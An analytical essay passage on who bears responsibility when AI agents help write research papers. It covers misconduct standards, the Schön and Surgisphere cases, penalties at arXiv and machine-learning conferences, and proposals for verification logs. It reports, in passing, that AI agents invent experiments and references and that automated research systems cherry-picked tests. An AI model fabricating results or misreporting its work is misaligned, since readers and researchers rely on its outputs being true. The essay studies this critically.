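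A better defence is that the researcher didn't know about the risk. The rule requires a known risk, so investigators would look for evidence that the researcher knew agents invent results. They might find it in emails, in warnings from the company that sells the agent, or in a journal's submission form. A researcher who had read Zhang and colleagues' comparison of agents' papers with the underlying files could hardly claim not to know. Someone who had never heard of the problem would be careless rather than reckless. This is a weakness in the rule, because it rewards people for not finding out how their tools go wrong.

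The researcher could also argue that they weren't indifferent, since they read the draft. Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct* points out that HHS originally proposed to define recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", which would have covered people who checked badly. The final wording is more lenient, so the checking researcher, who spent weeks on the paper but missed one invented experiment, is probably safe. The approving researcher is not, because reading a draft can't reveal whether an experiment took place. If they knew that agents invent results and never opened the files, they did nothing about that risk, and a university could reasonably call them reckless.

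The boundary between careless and reckless supervision is still vague. Several universities and researchers asked HHS for examples to help them tell the two apart. HHS rewrote the definition in response, but examples would have been more useful.

Denmark's 2017 law on research misconduct covers the same three offences, but the researcher must have acted wilfully or with gross negligence. Gross negligence is a serious failure to take the care others can reasonably expect, so ignorance of the risk would be a weaker defence there than in the US. A national board decides these cases instead of the researcher's university. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, revised in 2023, also lists hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice. A researcher who hid the agent's role would breach the code even if every result in the paper were correct.

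### Co-authors who could not vouch for the work

Scientists were signing papers they couldn't vouch for long before there were agents, and two well-known scandals show what happened to them.

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a series of remarkable results on tiny electronic devices. In 2002 a committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley examined 24 allegations against him and found misconduct in 16. Schön had made the devices, taken the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone, and no co-author had witnessed the most important results. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the raw data.

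The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It also thought most of them had taken enough professional responsibility for the papers, but it left that question open for Bertram Batlogg, the senior member of the team, because scientists had never agreed on what responsibilities a person in that position had. Later that year, the American Physical Society issued guidelines that make co-authors responsible for the whole paper if they lead the research or are accountable for its critical data. Co-authors who made a limited contribution are responsible mainly for that contribution.

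The Schön inquiry found that trusting a dishonest colleague isn't misconduct in itself. The sole author of an agent-written paper can take less comfort from this, because Schön's co-authors relied on a trained physicist who had a career to lose and who could be held responsible once the fraud came to light. Under the society's guidelines, a sole author would answer for everything.

In the Surgisphere case, the co-authors relied on a company for their data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. Surgisphere's chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. When other scientists questioned the data, the company refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset. The other three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, less than two weeks after it came out, because they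 could no longer vouch for the data. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper, whose authors acknowledged that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

That September, *The Lancet* began to require that more than one author had accessed and verified the data, and that the paper named them. Where academics work with a company, one of those named must be an academic. A sole author could not meet this requirement as worded, however thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. ICMJE's 2026 rule on data access is similar but milder.

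Like the Surgisphere co-authors, the approving researcher put their name to results from a source they hadn't inspected. The co-authors could say the company had kept the data from them, but the researcher had all the agent's files and didn't look at them.

### Penalties for unchecked AI content

Conferences and preprint servers have recently started to punish authors for not checking their papers, without waiting for a university to find misconduct. Most cases involve references to works that don't exist, because that is easy to prove.

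The best-known penalty is arXiv's. The server already held authors responsible for everything in a paper they sign. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained that authors lose the right to post for a year if a submission contains clear proof that they didn't check what a language model generated. In such cases, he said, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that such proof includes invented references and notes that the model left in the text, for example one telling the author to insert the actual experimental data. After the year, some authors may post only work that has passed peer review, a restriction that typically ends after three such papers.

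Leading machine-learning conferences have imposed penalties too. ICLR announced in November 2025 that invented references breached its code of ethics. Its software also flagged some genuine references, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated. ICLR later explained that at least three people therefore checked each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. ACL rejected some submissions for invented references during review, then found more of them in its final checks of accepted papers. It rejected these papers too, although some authors may already have made travel plans, because it considered using a machine to make up a citation as bad as making one up oneself.

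Other penalties were for breaking rules about AI, whether or not the paper contained a mistake. NeurIPS required people to write the text of its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, and enforced this with detection software. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in March 2026, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, that ICML had rejected papers because one of their authors broke its rules on language models while reviewing for the conference.

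| Venue | What the authors did | Papers affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, since May 2026 | Left clear signs of unchecked AI output | No total published | One-year ban, sometimes followed by a peer-review requirement |
| ICLR 2026 | Cited works that don't exist | Some of the 779 rejected for all kinds of violations | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Cited works that don't exist | More than 100 accepted papers | Rejection, with the option of resubmitting in the normal way |
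| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Had AI write much of the text | 178 (18.4% of submissions) | Rejection |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Possibly did the same | 123 (12.7%) | Had to supply evidence or face rejection |
| ICML 2026 | Broke AI rules as reviewers | 497 (about 2%) | Rejection |

These penalties reach only some offenders. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors had included 146,932 invented references in 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) discusses at least 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted for NeurIPS 2025, with fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted it could be enforced at scale, according to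 Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

An invented reference seems less serious than an invented result, because a paper with a bad reference can still have sound experiments, whereas an invented result is itself a false finding. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that the two deserve the same response, which seems too harsh. But Dietterich's inference is a reasonable starting point. Looking up a reference takes a minute, so an author who didn't do that may well have skipped the harder checks, and it is fair to ask them for evidence that they did them.

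This evidence may soon disappear. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past", and ScientistTwo's papers already contained none. But an agent that cites real papers can still invent an experiment. To detect that, venues would have to compare a paper with its underlying files, which takes much longer than searching for a title.

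Since October, arXiv has also limited each author to two papers a month. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report in *Nature*, says arXiv set the limit because fewer than 300 volunteers have to screen all submissions, which rose from about 30,000 a month in the spring and early summer to 40,000 in September. The limit protects the volunteers, but it slows down careful authors as well as careless ones, and co-authors can get round it by taking turns to submit.

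### Recording who checked what

Mo proposes that every paper name the person responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions. One author might have verified the code, another the statistics and a third the literature review. A reader who finds an error in the statistics would then know whom to ask.

This would help most in teams, since a sole author's name would appear beside every item. Even so, the approving researcher would find the list awkward to fill in. Someone who has checked nothing can still sincerely sign a general promise to take responsibility, but someone who states that theyverified the code without having opened it is lying. The university would then have evidence of deliberate dishonesty and would not have to argue over what counts as indifference.

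A list can leave gaps between its items, though. Someone may have checked the code and someone else the statistics without anybody noticing that the code measured the wrong thing. An older proposal, made by Rennie, Yank and Emanuel in 1997 and revived by Schuklenk, is to have one person, the guarantor, answer for the entire paper. But in a large project no single person knows enough to judge every part. The two proposals work better together, because the guarantor could then make sure that a competent person has checked each part and that the parts fit together, which is feasible even with many specialists.

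Neither record shows whether the checks happened. To find out, a journal or university would need the agent's logs, which Mo thinks researchers should save automatically as the work proceeds, along with the prompts, model version and settings. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, whom Mo cites, evaluated two automated research systems and found that faults such as cherry-picked tests were easy to miss in the finished paper and that detecting them required the logs and code.

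Logs would also help honest authors. In the standing example, a university could see from them that the checking researcher had rerun the key results before submission and that the approving researcher had never opened a file. A university needs this kind of evidence to distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness, and Schön's investigators lacked most of it. The US rules generally allow allegations about research up to six years old, so researchers should keep their logs for at least that long, ideally somewhere they can't alter them later.

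NeurIPS already asks some authors for something similar. The 123 authors or teams under suspicion had to provide an online version history of their paper, marking the version before they used AI, the one just after the AI's main edits, and the final one. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The organisers put the burden of proof on authors and expect such records to become standard. The procedure suits essays that people planned and AI polished, but an agent-written paper could not pass because it would have no earlier human version.

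Mo acknowledges several drawbacks to keeping complete logs. The logs take up storage, may contain private data and could put poorer research groups at a disadvantage. People may also be less willing to try odd ideas if somebody might read the record later. Nobody will read most of it. Mo suggests automated checks for routine matters, human inspection of random samples and anything suspicious, and full human review only for the most important claims.

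### Is the author there only to take the blame?

An agent can work for weeks and make thousands of decisions. Mo imagines a laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a chemical compound, 1% of them because of quirks in the data rather than a real biological effect. Nobody could review them all to find the hundred bad ones. If a person signs the resulting paper, journals may seem to want a human name only to have someone to punish.

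The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Punishing them is unfair, and it is unlikely to prevent the next failure because they couldn't have prevented this one.

The usual reply is that the author chose to submit the paper, and in the standing example this is a good reply. An operator taking over from a failing autopilot may have only seconds to act, but a researcher can wait as long as necessary before submitting. If 40 experiments are too many to check, they can leave some out, find a co-author who understands the rest, or tell readers which results nobody has verified. Having another agent do the checking would also help, but as Mo points out, somebody still has to decide whether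 to trust that agent.

On this reply, the approving researcher is to blame for telling readers that the results were fit to rely on, with no idea whether this was true. That researcher didn't invent the data, and a university would be unfair to treat them as if they had. The checking researcher had good grounds for telling readers the results were reliable. If a competent check missed an invented experiment, the researcher owes readers a prompt correction, as Resnik and colleagues' duty of accountability requires, but doesn't deserve a ban.

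Listed authors can be blamed for submitting a paper only if they actually chose to submit it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they all agreed to be listed, and that it wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member had posted something without permission. ICML, by contrast, rejected 497 papers over the conduct of 398 reviewers, so the reviewers' co-authors had their papers rejected too, even if they had done nothing wrong.

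A doctoral student whose supervisor expects a paper a month has agreed to be listed, but may not have had the time to check the agent's work or the standing to refuse. Yin found that invented references were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, so penalties for them will often fall on people with little power. The objection is strongest in these cases. Banning the student does nothing about the supervisor who set the target. If the supervisor knew that nobody had time to check, a university should ask whether the supervisor was the reckless one.
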